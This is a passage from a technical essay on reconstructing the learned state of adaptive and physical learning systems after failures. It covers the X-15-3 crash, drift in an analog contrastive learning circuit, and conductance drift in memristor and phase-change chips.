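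The controller's design survived on paper, so researchers could still find out how g worked nearly half a century after the crash. Honeywell's engineers had written a seven-part series of reports for the Air Force on the MH-96 and its tests. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the controller, and it cites three of those reports and a separate account that Honeywell published in 1963.

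### Fifty years of explanations

The Air Force and NASA's accident board reported in January 1968, without analysing the adaptive system in detail. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended giving the control room a display of the aircraft's heading and screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. These measures may have been sensible, but they would not have stopped the tail from oscillating.

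Thompson and Welsh, who looked more closely at the controller, thought that faster actuators, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or an electric control stick with no mechanical backup could each have prevented this failure. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical limits.

Shorter accounts tended to drop the qualifications. NASA's public history of the programme still says that the adaptive system "caused the vehicle to begin oscillating", and The Aviationist says much the same. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, cites the crash as an example of the disastrous consequences of early adaptive controllers whose stability nobody had proved. Specialists in human factors had a different emphasis, and Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012) put the crash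 in the part of *Breaking the Mishap Chain* on physiological factors. Each field could find its own lesson partly because so many things had gone wrong at once.

The sharpest disagreement is over what the electrical fault did. According to Thompson and Welsh's account, which is based on the telemetry, noise lowered the gains and so disabled the automatic thrusters. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the accident in simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). In the 2008 conference paper that preceded it, Dydek and colleagues represented the fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. They wrote that flight data from the crash were not available and that much of the information could be reconstructed from the radio transcript, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the aircraft's altitude, attitude and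 pitch gain in 1970.

The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun and developed an oscillation. This closely resembles the real flight, but the heading drifted because the assumed damage affected only one side. The model described in 2008 had an engine, tail surfaces and a rudder but no thrusters, so it couldn't test whether losing them mattered. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

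They then replaced the MH-96 in the simulation with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight safely. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers. The experiment is decent evidence that the newer controller copes better with a damaged tail surface. Much less can be inferred from it about the crash on 15 November 1967, because the evidence points to a different fault that day.

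Explanations of why Adams let the aircraft turn sideways also differ. The board suspected vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They put more weight on the attitude display, which had two modes. Adams's control movements after he switched to the manual thrusters made sense if he was reading the display as though it were in the other mode. He was also extremely busy, and nobody had told him that his controls might be unreliable. The 2014 reviewers thought ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by calling off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. In the 2008 simulation, by contrast, the aircraft turned without any pilot error.

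Dydek and colleagues attributed the final oscillation to gains that no longer suited the aircraft after its behaviour suddenly changed. Their 2008 paper gives the tail surfaces a range of 30 degrees either way but mentions no limit on their speed. The replacement controller described in 2010 also allowed for limits on the size of a movement. During the real oscillation, the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. A simulated oscillation without a speed limit would have had a different cause, even if it looked similar on a graph.

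Orr and Dennehy, two members of NASA's review team, reproduced the oscillation in a 2017 paper and traced it to the controller's structural filters and the actuators' speed limit. The filters were there to stop the high-gain controller from amplifying vibrations at the tail's natural frequency. But a filter that blocks one frequency also delays signals at lower frequencies, which makes a control loop easier to destabilise. NASA had described this problem in 1971. The filter caused limit cycles during development, so the engineers accepted a weaker filter and lowered the maximum and minimum gains.

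The filters and actuators belonged to the fixed part of the machine, f in the earlier notation. If they were responsible, a controller with no learning component could have failed in the same way at a high enough gain. But the adaptive circuit had left the gain at its maximum, and Thompson and Welsh's simulations pointed to a lower gain, set by the controller or the pilot, as the remedy. The two explanations are compatible because the masked signal explains the high gain, and the filters and actuators explain why it led to a destructive oscillation. How much blame the adaptation deserves depends on how far the gain would have had to fall for the oscillation to stop.

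Barshi and colleagues say Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the manual thrusters but apparently forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Even without the oscillation, he might not have survived. NASA's 1971 report put a low probability on a successful re-entry from high altitude without a system to damp the aircraft's motion. Turning down the gain might have been safer than switching off the controller.

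### Three gains and millions of weights

The X-15-3 crash was easier to investigate than the failure of a larger learning system might be, because the MH-96's three gains fit easily into a telemetry stream and each had a plain physical meaning. An engineer who sees the pitch gain at 100 percent in dense air knows at once that something is wrong. Later aircraft have flown with learning controllers that have many more adjustable values, which are harder to log. A single weight in a neural network also seldom means anything by itself, so an investigator with a perfect log of a million weights might still not know which of them mattered.

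The MH-96 also retained little from earlier operation. Its gains followed current flight conditions, and the circuit kept returning them to the critical value, whether they had started too high or too low. An error in a reconstructed starting gain would therefore tend to disappear as a simulation ran, whereas a similar error may grow in a network that accumulates what it learns over months. The 64 earlier flights of the X-15-3 helped engineers understand the design, but they had not lastingly changed how the controller behaved.

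Even the fixed parts of the X-15 have become harder to reconstruct. Lorenzo and colleagues studied a 1962 flight on which Neil Armstrong temporarily lost control of the X-15-3. Although the aircraft was famous and thoroughly documented, they found that the surviving wind-tunnel data were incomplete and had to estimate the missing values with a computer program. For a physical learner, such data may never have existed.

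If the telemetry had left out the gains, investigators would still have known that the nose drifted, that Adams turned the wrong way, and that an adaptive controller was running when the tail began to oscillate. They could easily have blamed the drift on Adams's vertigo and the oscillation on the adaptation, which is roughly what many accounts did anyway. They would have had little reason to suspect that noise had switched off the thrusters, since Adams had no warning of it and the aircraft responded whenever he manoeuvred.

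## A circuit that trains itself and keeps drifting

The X-15's controller had three gains, and its circuit kept pulling each of them back towards a value set by the flight conditions. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania have built a learning circuit with 32 adjustable values, and many combinations of those values do the same job equally well. Nothing pulls the circuit back to any one combination, and slight faults in its components push it from one to another for as long as it learns. The circuit is the kind of physical learner Hinton had in mind, although so far it has only worked in a laboratory. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, suggest that later versions could be used in sensors, robot controllers and medical devices.

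### How the circuit learns

The group calls the design a contrastive local learning network. It has 32 adjustable elements connecting 16 junctions. Each element is a transistor that acts as a variable resistor. The voltage on the transistor's control terminal, the gate, sets how easily current flows, and a capacitor holds that voltage by storing charge. The conductance K of one element is

K = S · (G − V_T − V̄),

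where G is its gate voltage, V_T is a threshold of about 0.7 volts, V̄ is the average of the voltages at its two ends, and S is a constant of the transistor. The 32 gate voltages are the learned state.

To use the circuit, an experimenter sets the voltages at some junctions as inputs and reads the voltage at another as the output. Current spreads through the network and the voltages settle in about a microsecond, without any program calculating the output.

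Training compares two conditions. In the free condition, the experimenter applies only the inputs. In the clamped condition, the experimenter also forces the output to the right answer, or part of the way there. One network can't be in both conditions at once, so the group built two copies and connected each pair of matching transistors to a single capacitor. A small circuit at each pair then changes the gate voltage at the rate

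dG/dt = A₀ · (V_F² − V_C²),

where V_F is the voltage across the transistor in the free network, V_C is the voltage across its twin in the clamped network, and A₀ is a constant that depends on the components of the learning circuit.

Suppose two elements with equal conductances sit in series between a 1-volt input and ground, with the output taken between them. The free output is 0.5 volts. The trainer wants 0.25 volts, so the output is clamped there in the clamped network. The upper element has 0.5 volts across it in the free network and 0.75 in the clamped one, so V_F² − V_C² is negative and its conductance falls. The lower element has 0.5 volts across it in the free network and 0.25 in the clamped one, so its conductance rises. Both changes lower the free output, and in a perfect circuit they stop when the free output reaches 0.25 volts.

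Each element can adjust its conductance using only the voltages across it in the free and clamped networks, V_F and V_C. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (Dillavou and Mishra, 2025) gives a short proof. An element with conductance K and voltage V across it uses power K·V². Let C be the total power in the clamped network minus the total in the free one. C is zero when the output is already right and positive otherwise, so reducing C trains the network. Changing one conductance alters the power directly, and also indirectly by shifting voltages throughout the network. The indirect effect is almost zero because the voltages have already settled where total power is lowest, and a small shift away from a minimum barely changes the total. That leaves the direct effect, V_C² − V_F², which the element can measure.

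This makes training fast and simple. The circuit learned XOR in about five seconds. XOR gives one output if its two inputs match and another if they differ, and no network of ordinary resistors can learn it. Training this way also means that no part of the machine needs a list of the weights or of the examples that shaped them. Dillavou and Mishra note that storing past experience for later training, a common technique in digital systems, would require extensive extra hardware.

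### Bow-ties

Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks* that their circuit kept learning after its answers were right, whereas a perfect circuit would stop. They trained the circuit on one task for half of a period τ and on a second task for the other half, and repeated this until its behaviour settled into a pattern. In one pair of tasks, the circuit had to sort points into two classes, with each class treated as a task. In the other pair, each task was a single input with a single correct output. For each pair, some set of gate voltages could satisfy both tasks, so a perfect circuit would have found it and stayed there.

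With a period of 0.2 seconds, the errors in the sorting experiment stayed fairly constant. With a period of 3 seconds, the circuit got worse at each task while it trained on the other. The error on the idle task kept changing after the error on the active task had levelled off. Anyone monitoring only the active task would have thought the circuit had finished learning, although its gate voltages were still changing.

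The researchers then built a smaller network with two adjustable elements and one fixed resistor, so they could plot its state as a point on a plane. The states that solve one task form a line, and the lines for two compatible tasks cross at the state that solves both. The point moved quickly to the line for the active task and then drifted slowly along it. When the task changed, it did the same on the other line, tracing a bow-tie shape. The network ended up in the same cycle wherever it started, even at the crossing. Random noise would not produce such smooth and repeatable paths, so the researchers suspected a steady error in the learning circuits.

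Their model adds one term to the learning rule:

dG/dt = −γ · ∂C/∂G + B.

Here G is the list of all gate voltages, ∂C/∂G is the change in C for a small change in each voltage, γ is the learning rate (A₀ divided by S), and B is a list of constant biases, one for each element.

Near a solution, the effect of B depends on the direction. Let z be the distance from the solution along one combination of gate voltages, b the part of B that pushes along it, and m a number that measures how steeply C rises on either side. Then

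dz/dt = −m·z + b.

If m is positive, the pull back towards the solution grows with distance until it balances the push, and the state stops at z = b/m, slightly off the right answer. If m is zero, the direction is flat, meaning that moving along it changes several weights together but leaves performance on the trained task the same. Nothing then opposes the push, so z changes by b every second until a gate voltage reaches the limit of its range.

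A network with many weights and few training examples has many flat directions. Near a solution, each example with a single output can constrain at most one combination of gate voltages. The circuit's 2023 curve-fitting task had eight examples, so the voltages were free to drift in at least 24 of the 32 directions. After more than a second of training, many gate voltages had often reached the top or bottom of their range.

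### Measuring the bias

The group traced most of the bias to the chip that computes the squared voltages, whose output is off by about 5 millivolts. This error can change a gate voltage by about 2.3 volts per second. Differences between the twin networks contribute roughly a tenth as much. The bias is less than 1 percent of the learning signal at its strongest, which can change a gate voltage by about 280 volts per second. But a gate voltage has a range of only about 5 volts, so an unopposed bias of this size could push it across that range in just over two seconds of learning.

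With B measured separately and no other adjustments, the model predicted the small network's errors and the length of its cycles well. It was less accurate about the shape of the cycles, probably because it treats B as constant. In one experiment, the two elements had biases of 2.9 and 4.7 volts per second. In another, the researchers added a resistor to the first element, and its bias became −0.3. The second element's bias also fell, to 2.0, although they had not altered that element. They had changed one of the tasks and measured at a different point, so the drop suggests that the bias depends partly on the state of the network.

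An investigator who knew B could calculate much of the drift. In the small network, the starting point wouldn't matter, because the cycle is always the same for a given pair of tasks and period. But B isn't in the design documents, because it comes from small differences between nominally identical parts. The researchers say that predicting its direction isn't feasible, and they found it by watching an intact circuit drift. A sister unit would have its own biases, so an investigator who measured those would learn little about a circuit that had burned.

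### Two states with the same answer

The two-element circuit described above is a voltage divider. If K₁ is the conductance between the input and the output, and K₂ the conductance between the output and ground, the output as a fraction of the input is

K₁ / (K₁ + K₂).

Conductances of 1 and 3, in any unit, give a quarter, and so do conductances of 2 and 6. The flat direction is scaling both by the same factor, which leaves the result unchanged.

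Suppose the bias adds 0.1 per second to each conductance. Training cancels the part that would change their ratio, leaving 0.04 per second for K₁ and 0.12 for K₂. The conductances then drift from (1, 3) to (2, 6) in 25 seconds, while the circuit's output stays very close to a quarter.

Now a load with a conductance of 1 connects the output to ground. In an accident, the load could be a damaged wire or a motor that the circuit suddenly has to drive.

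| State (K₁, K₂) | Output on the trained task | Output with the load | Current drawn without the load, per volt of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| (2, 6) | 0.25 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 1.50 |

Equipment that needed at least 0.21 to work would fail with the first circuit and keep working with the second. A later test on the trained task can't show which state the circuit was in, because both states pass with the same result.

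Other measurements can distinguish the two circuits. If the circuit survives, an investigator can attach the load and measure the output r. Every state that solves the task has the form (K, 3K), so K = r / (1 − 4r), and a reading of 0.20 means K is 1. This gives the state at the time of the test, which is the state at the time of the accident only if learning has been off in between. The divider has only one flat direction, so one extra measurement is enough. A network with 24 flat directions would need at least 24 independent measurements. The second circuit also draws twice as much current as the first, so a record of the current before the accident would have distinguished them even if the circuit was later destroyed.

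The group's first circuit, which used digital resistors with 128 settings, drifted in a very similar way. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2022) trained a two-element divider in *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* and found that the ratio of the resistances stayed nearly constant while both resistances drifted. Here the cause was mainly noise. When the free and clamped voltages differed by less than about 0.01 volts, the circuit sometimes moved a resistance the wrong way. An investigator can't calculate these random errors from any description of the components. But each resistance moved up or down by one setting at every training step, so a log with one bit per resistor per step would have recorded the whole path.

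A 16-element version of that circuit learned the same one-output task three times, with other tasks in between, and ended with different resistances each time. A readout from the last time a machine did the same job may therefore not reflect its state when it failed.

### Attempts to control the drift

With ordinary clamping, the free and clamped conditions become more alike as the output approaches the right answer. The learning signal fades while the bias B stays the same, so the bias matters more. The 2026 paper introduces overclamping, which always pushes the clamped output a fixed distance in the right direction. To avoid overshooting, it leaves learning switched on for a time proportional to the remaining error.

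The researchers tested overclamping by having the full circuit sort eight points, arranged in a ring, into two classes. They used rings of five sizes and divided each ring in eight ways. With ordinary clamping, the circuit did passably when the points were far apart but got rapidly worse as the ring shrank. With overclamping, it made no classification errors. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on the same hardware. The circuit needed overclamping to show double descent, a pattern known from digital networks in which errors on new data rise and then fall as the number of weights grows relative to the training data.

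Both experiments measured accuracy, but neither reports how much drift remained in the flat directions. A stronger learning signal acts mainly on combinations of gate voltages that affect the output, so it can do little to keep the others from drifting. Shorter learning times would slow the drift, but the researchers lengthened them again as the errors shrank, to keep the total roughly constant. The drift should stop once the circuit gets every example right by a wide enough margin, because the method then skips them all and learning stays off. A machine that kept encountering new situations might never reach that point.

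*Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks* (Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu, 2025) proposes that an element should ignore any learning signal below a threshold. In its simulations, resistor networks learned one task and then another. Without a threshold, every element changed during both tasks, and the network almost completely forgot the first. With a suitable threshold, only 15 to 20 percent of the elements changed, and the combined error fell by up to a factor of 100.

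They expect a threshold to reduce the effects of bias and noise as well, though they report no simulation that tests this on a biased circuit. A threshold might also help an investigator. The elements that changed were mostly near each task's inputs and outputs, so a readout would show which parts of the network had learned something and which still had their original values.

### When the power goes off

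Some other learning hardware keeps its state without power, but this circuit's capacitors gradually lose their charge. Dillavou and colleagues warned in 2023 that the stored gate voltages have "poor memory fidelity over time", and that practical versions would probably need digital storage at each element. They didn't say how long the voltages last, and nobody appears to have published a figure for this circuit with the power off.

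A rough estimate is possible from the size of the capacitors:

time = capacitance × voltage lost ÷ leakage current.

The 2023 circuit used 22-microfarad capacitors, and most of the 2026 experiments used 2.2-microfarad ones.

| Leakage current | Capacitor | Time to lose 40 millivolts | Time to lose 1 volt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanoampere | 22 µF | 15 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1 nanoampere | 2.2 µF | 1.5 minutes | 37 minutes |
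| 1 microampere | 22 µF | 0.9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 1 microampere | 2.2 µF | 0.09 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The group's equipment can resolve differences as small as 40 millivolts in a single reading. One input of the multiplier chip draws about a microampere in normal operation. Leakage with the power off could be higher than that, because the kinds of switches and amplifiers attached to these capacitors usually contain protective diodes, which can conduct when the supply voltage disappears. An investigator would be wise to assume that the learned state is gone within seconds of a power failure.

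Reading the state of a working circuit is easier, but the equipment must already be in place. The experimenters first freeze learning with a switch that acts on every element. Each capacitor has its own amplifier, since connecting a meter directly would drain some of the charge. Other switches then connect the amplifiers one at a time to a converter, which rounds each voltage to the nearest 40 millivolts or so. All this needs power. If someone restored power to a damaged circuit without making sure learning was frozen, a gate voltage could change by 2 volts in one second.

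Forty millivolts is under 1 percent of a gate's range, but it can change the conductance by a much larger percentage. With V̄ at 0.2 volts, the formula for K gives a change of about 1 percent when the gate is at 5 volts and 13 percent when it is at 1.2 volts. The group often saw the circuit's output improve through changes too small for their equipment to detect. A full readout of this circuit is therefore only an approximate weight snapshot.

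It might still be good enough to set up a sister unit that gave similar answers. The thresholds of transistors of this type typically differ by about 10 millivolts, less than the rounding in the readout. But once somebody switched learning on, the second unit would drift according to its own biases. In the earlier notation, f carries over to another unit fairly well, but g does not.

A readout might also show what the circuit had been trained to do. Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian (2023), in *The Physical Effects of Learning*, found that training changes a physical network's responses in characteristic ways, so an outside observer can tell whether it was trained and for what tasks. They studied networks without bias. The 2026 paper lists as an open question whether drift preserves, weakens or strengthens these signs.

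### Simulation as a surrogate

If the circuit is gone, an investigator could simulate it. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a program for this in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*. It uses SPICE, the standard method for calculating the voltages and currents in a circuit from detailed models of its components, and includes the manufacturer's model of the transistor that the Pennsylvania group used. The program reproduced two tasks that the 32-element circuit had learned. The researchers then simulated much larger networks that don't exist as hardware.

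| Task | Elements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether radar echoes show structure in the upper atmosphere | 147 | 69 of 71 correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,247 | 353 of 360 correct |
| Writing sentences from a 122-word scientific vocabulary | 13,664 | 94.8% grammatical at the setting used in training |

A simulation can replace a saved copy for some purposes. An investigator can stop it at any moment, read any voltage exactly, and change one input while holding everything else fixed. For example, Pandey's team traced each digit's score back to individual pixels and could see which parts of a handwritten 3 counted as evidence for a 3.

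A simulated circuit may not be in the same state as the lost one, even if it performs equally well. The researchers trained three copies of the language network, each with different random variations in its transistors and different measurement noise. The average probability the copies gave to grammatical next words was 0.6847, 0.6847 and 0.6846, although their gate voltages differed. This is good evidence that a simulation can stand in for a lost circuit on the task it was trained for, but matching performance is very weak evidence that the gate voltages also match.

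To replay the learning itself, an investigator would need more. *In-memory learning and forgetting in networks with self-adjusting edge conductances*, by Durian, Dillavou and colleagues, reports that the conductances depend on their starting values and on the order in which the network received its training data. They also depend on B, but Pandey's simulations leave out the multiplier's output error, which causes most of the bias in the real circuit. The simulations do include differences between the twin networks, which cause a small part of it. Somebody could add the output error to the public program, but would have to get the values from the original hardware before it was lost. The simulations also assume a steady 27°C, which might be badly wrong for a machine that was overheating before it failed.

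The 2025 experiment by Dillavou and colleagues raises a more general concern, which they call the "simulation-reality gap". Small differences between real components and their models add up, so a simulation tends to become less faithful as the circuit grows. Pandey's team found that a trained digit network kept most of its accuracy even when its transistors varied more than ten times as much as the specifications suggest. That is reassuring about the answers a circuit gives once learning is off, but it doesn't show that a simulation would match a real circuit through weeks of learning.

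An investigator could simulate many circuits with different starting values and biases, discard those that don't match the recorded outputs, and run the accident's inputs through the rest. If nearly all of them fail in the same way, the exact state hardly matters. If they behave differently, the investigator at least learns the range of possible behaviors. For the divider, the states that match a recorded output of 0.25 give outputs anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.25 once the load is attached. One recorded value of the supply current would narrow that range to a single answer.

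## Memristor and phase-change chips that learn in place

The Pennsylvania circuit stores its learned weights as electric charge, which may leak away within seconds of a power failure. Memristor and phase-change chips store them in the structure of a solid material, so a chip recovered from a wreck a month later could still hold most of them. But the material keeps changing slowly after each write, so an investigator who reads the chip has to estimate its state on the day of the accident from its state on the day of the reading.

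### How a cell holds a weight

A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. In the common filament type, a conductive thread crosses a film of metal oxide between two electrodes. A "set" pulse builds up the thread and raises the conductance, while a "reset" pulse in the opposite direction dissolves part of the thread and lowers it.

Phase-change cells use heat to switch a material between crystal, which conducts well, and glass, which conducts badly. A short, strong current melts a small region, which then cools too fast to crystallise and becomes glass. A gentler pulse turns some of the glass back into crystal. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019) report that one cell can take a continuum of conductances spanning more than a factor of 100.

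A weight can be negative and a conductance can't, so designers usually give each weight two cells:

w = s · (G⁺ − G⁻),

where s is a fixed scale. The cells sit in a grid. Input voltages go in along the rows, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. The grid therefore does a network's multiplications and additions in one step.

These chips learn by sending pulses that slightly change the conductances of their memory cells. Some chips read the cell after each pulse and repeat until its conductance reaches a target. Others send one pulse in the right direction and don't check the result. This saves energy, but the new weight is never stored as a number anywhere on the chip.

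### Three chips that have learned

A group at Tsinghua University built the best-known example, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) described in *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip*. According to Zhang, Chu and Li (2024), in *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning*, the chip has two arrays. The larger has 156,800 memristors and holds weights that the group trained on an ordinary computer. The smaller has 2,000 memristors and holds the network's last 1,000 weights, which the chip trains itself. It calculates only the direction of each weight change, from the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors, and doesn't verify the result. In one demonstration, the chip steered a small car that chased a light. The researchers trained the network on dark scenes, and the chip then adapted to bright ones by changing only the last layer. If that car had hit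 someone, the originals of all but 1,000 of its weights would have been on a computer. Bela reported in the South China Morning Post at the time that the chip had not yet left the laboratory.

Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors to distinguish four species of bear. Each weight depended on the difference between two conductances, G⁺ and G⁻. Using only reset pulses of less than a volt, they reset G⁺ slightly to lower a weight and G⁻ to raise it. In their "forward-only" methods, each layer adjusts itself as data pass through, with no error signal travelling back from the output. Two such methods reached 89.5 and 89.6 percent accuracy, against 90.0 percent for standard training on the same devices. In these larger experiments the memristors stored and changed the weights,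 but a computer did the arithmetic using their measured conductances.

To test how well the states last, the researchers set 3,456 devices to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens (µS; 100 µS equals a resistance of 10,000 ohms) and checked them after 8, 20 and 90 days. The share that had moved by less than 3 µS was 94.1 percent after 8 days and 90.7 percent after 90 days. This stability is impressive for a product but a little less so for evidence, because 3 µS is 3 percent of the highest setting but 19 percent of the lowest, and about 320 devices had moved further than that by day 90.

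Reset-only training may also leave a rough history of changes to the weights. Each weight is the difference between two conductances. Each pulse normally lowers one of them, so their combined fall from the starting level suggests how many pulses the pair has received. An investigator could use this to find the weights that had changed most since the array was new. This would not work for every pair, since some devices responded erratically, and it requires a record of the starting level.

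In *An 8Mb Learning-Aware RRAM Compute-in-Memory Accelerator for Embodied Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2025 electronics conference paper, Yan, Zhan and colleagues at Peking University connected their memristor chip to a four-legged robot with a camera. The network judged which ground the robot could cross, and the robot's own sensors supplied the training signal, so nobody had to label the data. When the robot moved from indoors to outdoors, accuracy dropped briefly, then recovered as the chip adapted. Accuracy was higher still when the robot returned to the first outdoor site.

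This chip writes to its cells very unevenly. About 5 percent of them account for half the writing time, and in one test the busiest cell received 26,000 writes while the quietest received six. To spread the wear, the chip counts the writes to each row and column and periodically swaps busy ones with quiet ones. The counts would interest an investigator, but the paper does not mention recording when the writes happened. Because of the swaps, someone who reads a cell's conductance also needs the record of swaps to know which weight it belonged to.

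### The drift of phase-change cells

The glassy part of a phase-change cell is unstable. Its atoms keep settling after a write, and the conductance falls as they do:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t / t₀)^−ν.

Here t is the time since the last write, t₀ is an earlier reference time counted from the same write, and ν is the drift exponent. Joshi and colleagues measured an average ν of about 0.06 on their chip.

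Suppose an accident happens one hour after a cell's last write, and a laboratory reads the cell 30 days (720 hours) after that write. With ν = 0.05, the cell retains 720^−0.05, or about 72 percent, of the conductance it had at the time of the accident. The laboratory corrects for the loss by multiplying its reading by 720^0.05. If the true ν could be 0.01 higher or lower, the corrected value could be off by a factor of 720^0.01, or about 7 percent.

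The correction also depends heavily on when the chip last wrote to the cell. The next figures assume the same ν and a reading 30 days after the accident.

| Last write to the cell | Conductance lost between accident and reading | Error if ν is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute before the accident | 41% | 11% |
| 1 hour before | 28% | 7% |
| 1 day before | 16% | 3% |
| 30 days before | 3% | 0.7% |

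On a chip with frozen weights, all the cells were programmed at about the same time, so one scaling factor removes most of the drift. Joshi's team showed this with an image classifier that used two cells for each of its 361,722 weights. Its accuracy was 93.75 percent shortly after programming. Without correction, accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing, in roughly 1,000 seconds. With one scaling factor for each layer, it stayed above 92.6 percent for a day.

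To calculate those factors, the team compared the current through part of the array with the current through the same part just after programming. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes a similar check, which runs known test inputs immediately after programming and keeps the result as a reference. If a chip keeps learning, its next update makes that reference obsolete. Its cells were also last written at different times. In the month after an accident, a cell rewritten just beforehand loses 41 percent of its conductance, while a cell that had already been left alone for a month loses 3 percent. Drift therefore changes the weights relative to each other, and no single factor can restore them. Unless the chip recorded when it last wrote to each cell, the investigator has to guess how far each one has drifted.

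Even when the times are known, ν differs from cell to cell. *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) assumes a standard deviation of 0.02, which would raise the error in the example from 7 percent to 14 percent. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) found that this variation kept errors growing even on a chip with frozen weights and a global correction.

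Drift slows with time after a write, so an investigator may struggle to measure a cell's ν by watching it drift. Between the 30th and 31st day after a write, a cell with ν = 0.05 drifts by only 0.16 percent, which read noise could easily hide. The investigator could instead rewrite the cell and time the fresh drift, but rewriting destroys the original state. That could be reasonable once the laboratory has read everything it can, though ν also depends on how much of the cell is glass, so the new value might not quite match the old.

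Better cells may make much of this unnecessary. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) put a thin conductive layer alongside the phase-change material, so readings depend less on the unstable glass. One version of their cells had a median ν of 0.006, at which a cell in the 30-day example would lose about 4 percent. The prototype was a small array, and the improvement varied with the conductance level.

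### Relaxation in memristors

Memristors also change after a write, usually much faster at first and in a less predictable direction. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) found that most of the change came within one second of programming and that it was much slower after that. Engineers call this relaxation. In *A Fully Digital Relaxation-Aware Analog Programming Technique for HfOx RRAM Arrays* (2023), the highest and lowest of eight levels had hardly moved after 1,000 seconds. The levels in between had moved more, with the lower ones mostly rising and the higher ones going either way.

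The time of the last write therefore matters less for a memristor than for a phase-change cell, as long as it wasn't in the final second or so before the accident. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the random part of the shift has a standard deviation of

σ = 0.042 · log(t) + 0.4118 µS,

with t in seconds. If the logarithm is natural, σ grows from about 0.76 µS at one hour to 1.03 µS at 30 days. The investigator can't reverse a random shift in an individual cell, but can at least put a modest range around the reading.

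The size of the shift depends on how the chip wrote the state. Yan and colleagues found that the shift grew with the change made by the last pulse, so their chip finishes with small, low-voltage steps. This cut the relative error after 1,000 seconds by about 52 percent. Renaudineau's group attribute their devices' stability to never regrowing a filament during training.

Some memristors are far less stable. *Boosting the Memory Window of Memristive Stacks via Engineered Interfaces* (2025) simulated how the measured drift of a different material would affect a network that reads handwritten digits. After two days of simulated drift, the network misread more than 80 percent of the digits. A laboratory would need to examine a chip like that less than two days after receiving it.

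### Reading a chip that still works

Most experimental chips can read their own cells because their designers needed to check what they had written. Renaudineau's team read every device at each step of training in their multilayer experiments, and Joshi's team read their array repeatedly for a day. A reading on the French bench took 15 microseconds. At that rate, reading the Peking chip's roughly eight million cells one at a time would take about two minutes. Security researchers Rahman and Burleson (2025) warn in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* that someone could infer the weights through the surrounding circuits even without direct access to the cells.

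Two readings of the same cell will differ slightly, even if its state hasn't changed. According to *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one cause is charge that is temporarily trapped in the device and changes its effective resistance. An investigator can average many readings to reduce the noise, but in phase-change cells much of the noise fluctuates slowly, so readings taken in quick succession may all be off in the same direction.

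Each extra reading can also disturb the cell, because a read is a weaker version of a write. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) found that memristors with high resistance tended to shift under repeated reading, while those with low resistance mostly stayed stable. *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars* (2024) reported tests in which the high- and low-resistance states overlapped after 10 reads with the voltage in the set direction but remained distinct after 50 in the reset direction.

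Reading a chip at low voltage usually poses little danger to its weights. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) cites an extrapolation in which high-resistance states stay stable for years at read voltages up to 350 millivolts. Renaudineau's team read a trained array every two seconds for 25 hours, about 45,000 times per device, and its accuracy stayed within roughly half a percentage point. When they wrote nearly the same weights to the array with conventional set pulses and repeated the test, accuracy fell by almost three points. The safe number of readings therefore depends on how the weights were written as well as on the material, and a laboratory would do well to practise first on another chip of the same design.

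Switching the machine on is riskier than reading it, because the chip might resume learning, as the Pennsylvania circuit could, or swap its rows to even out wear. The machine might also recalibrate itself automatically. Joshi's most accurate correction does not change the phase-change cells, but it recalculates digital settings that the network uses to normalise its signals, which would overwrite the settings in force during the accident.

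Calibration can restore most of a classifier's accuracy without recovering the lost weights. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, studied floating-gate memory, which stores a weight as charge on an insulated part of a transistor. They measured how cells changed over 60 days and simulated the effect on an image classifier. Adjusting the read voltage and recalibrating brought its accuracy to 91.4 percent, close to the original 93.7. The voltage adjustment corrected the average loss. The remaining loss varied randomly from cell to cell, and recalibration could only compensate for its overall effect, without recovering what each cell had held.

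### Reading a damaged chip

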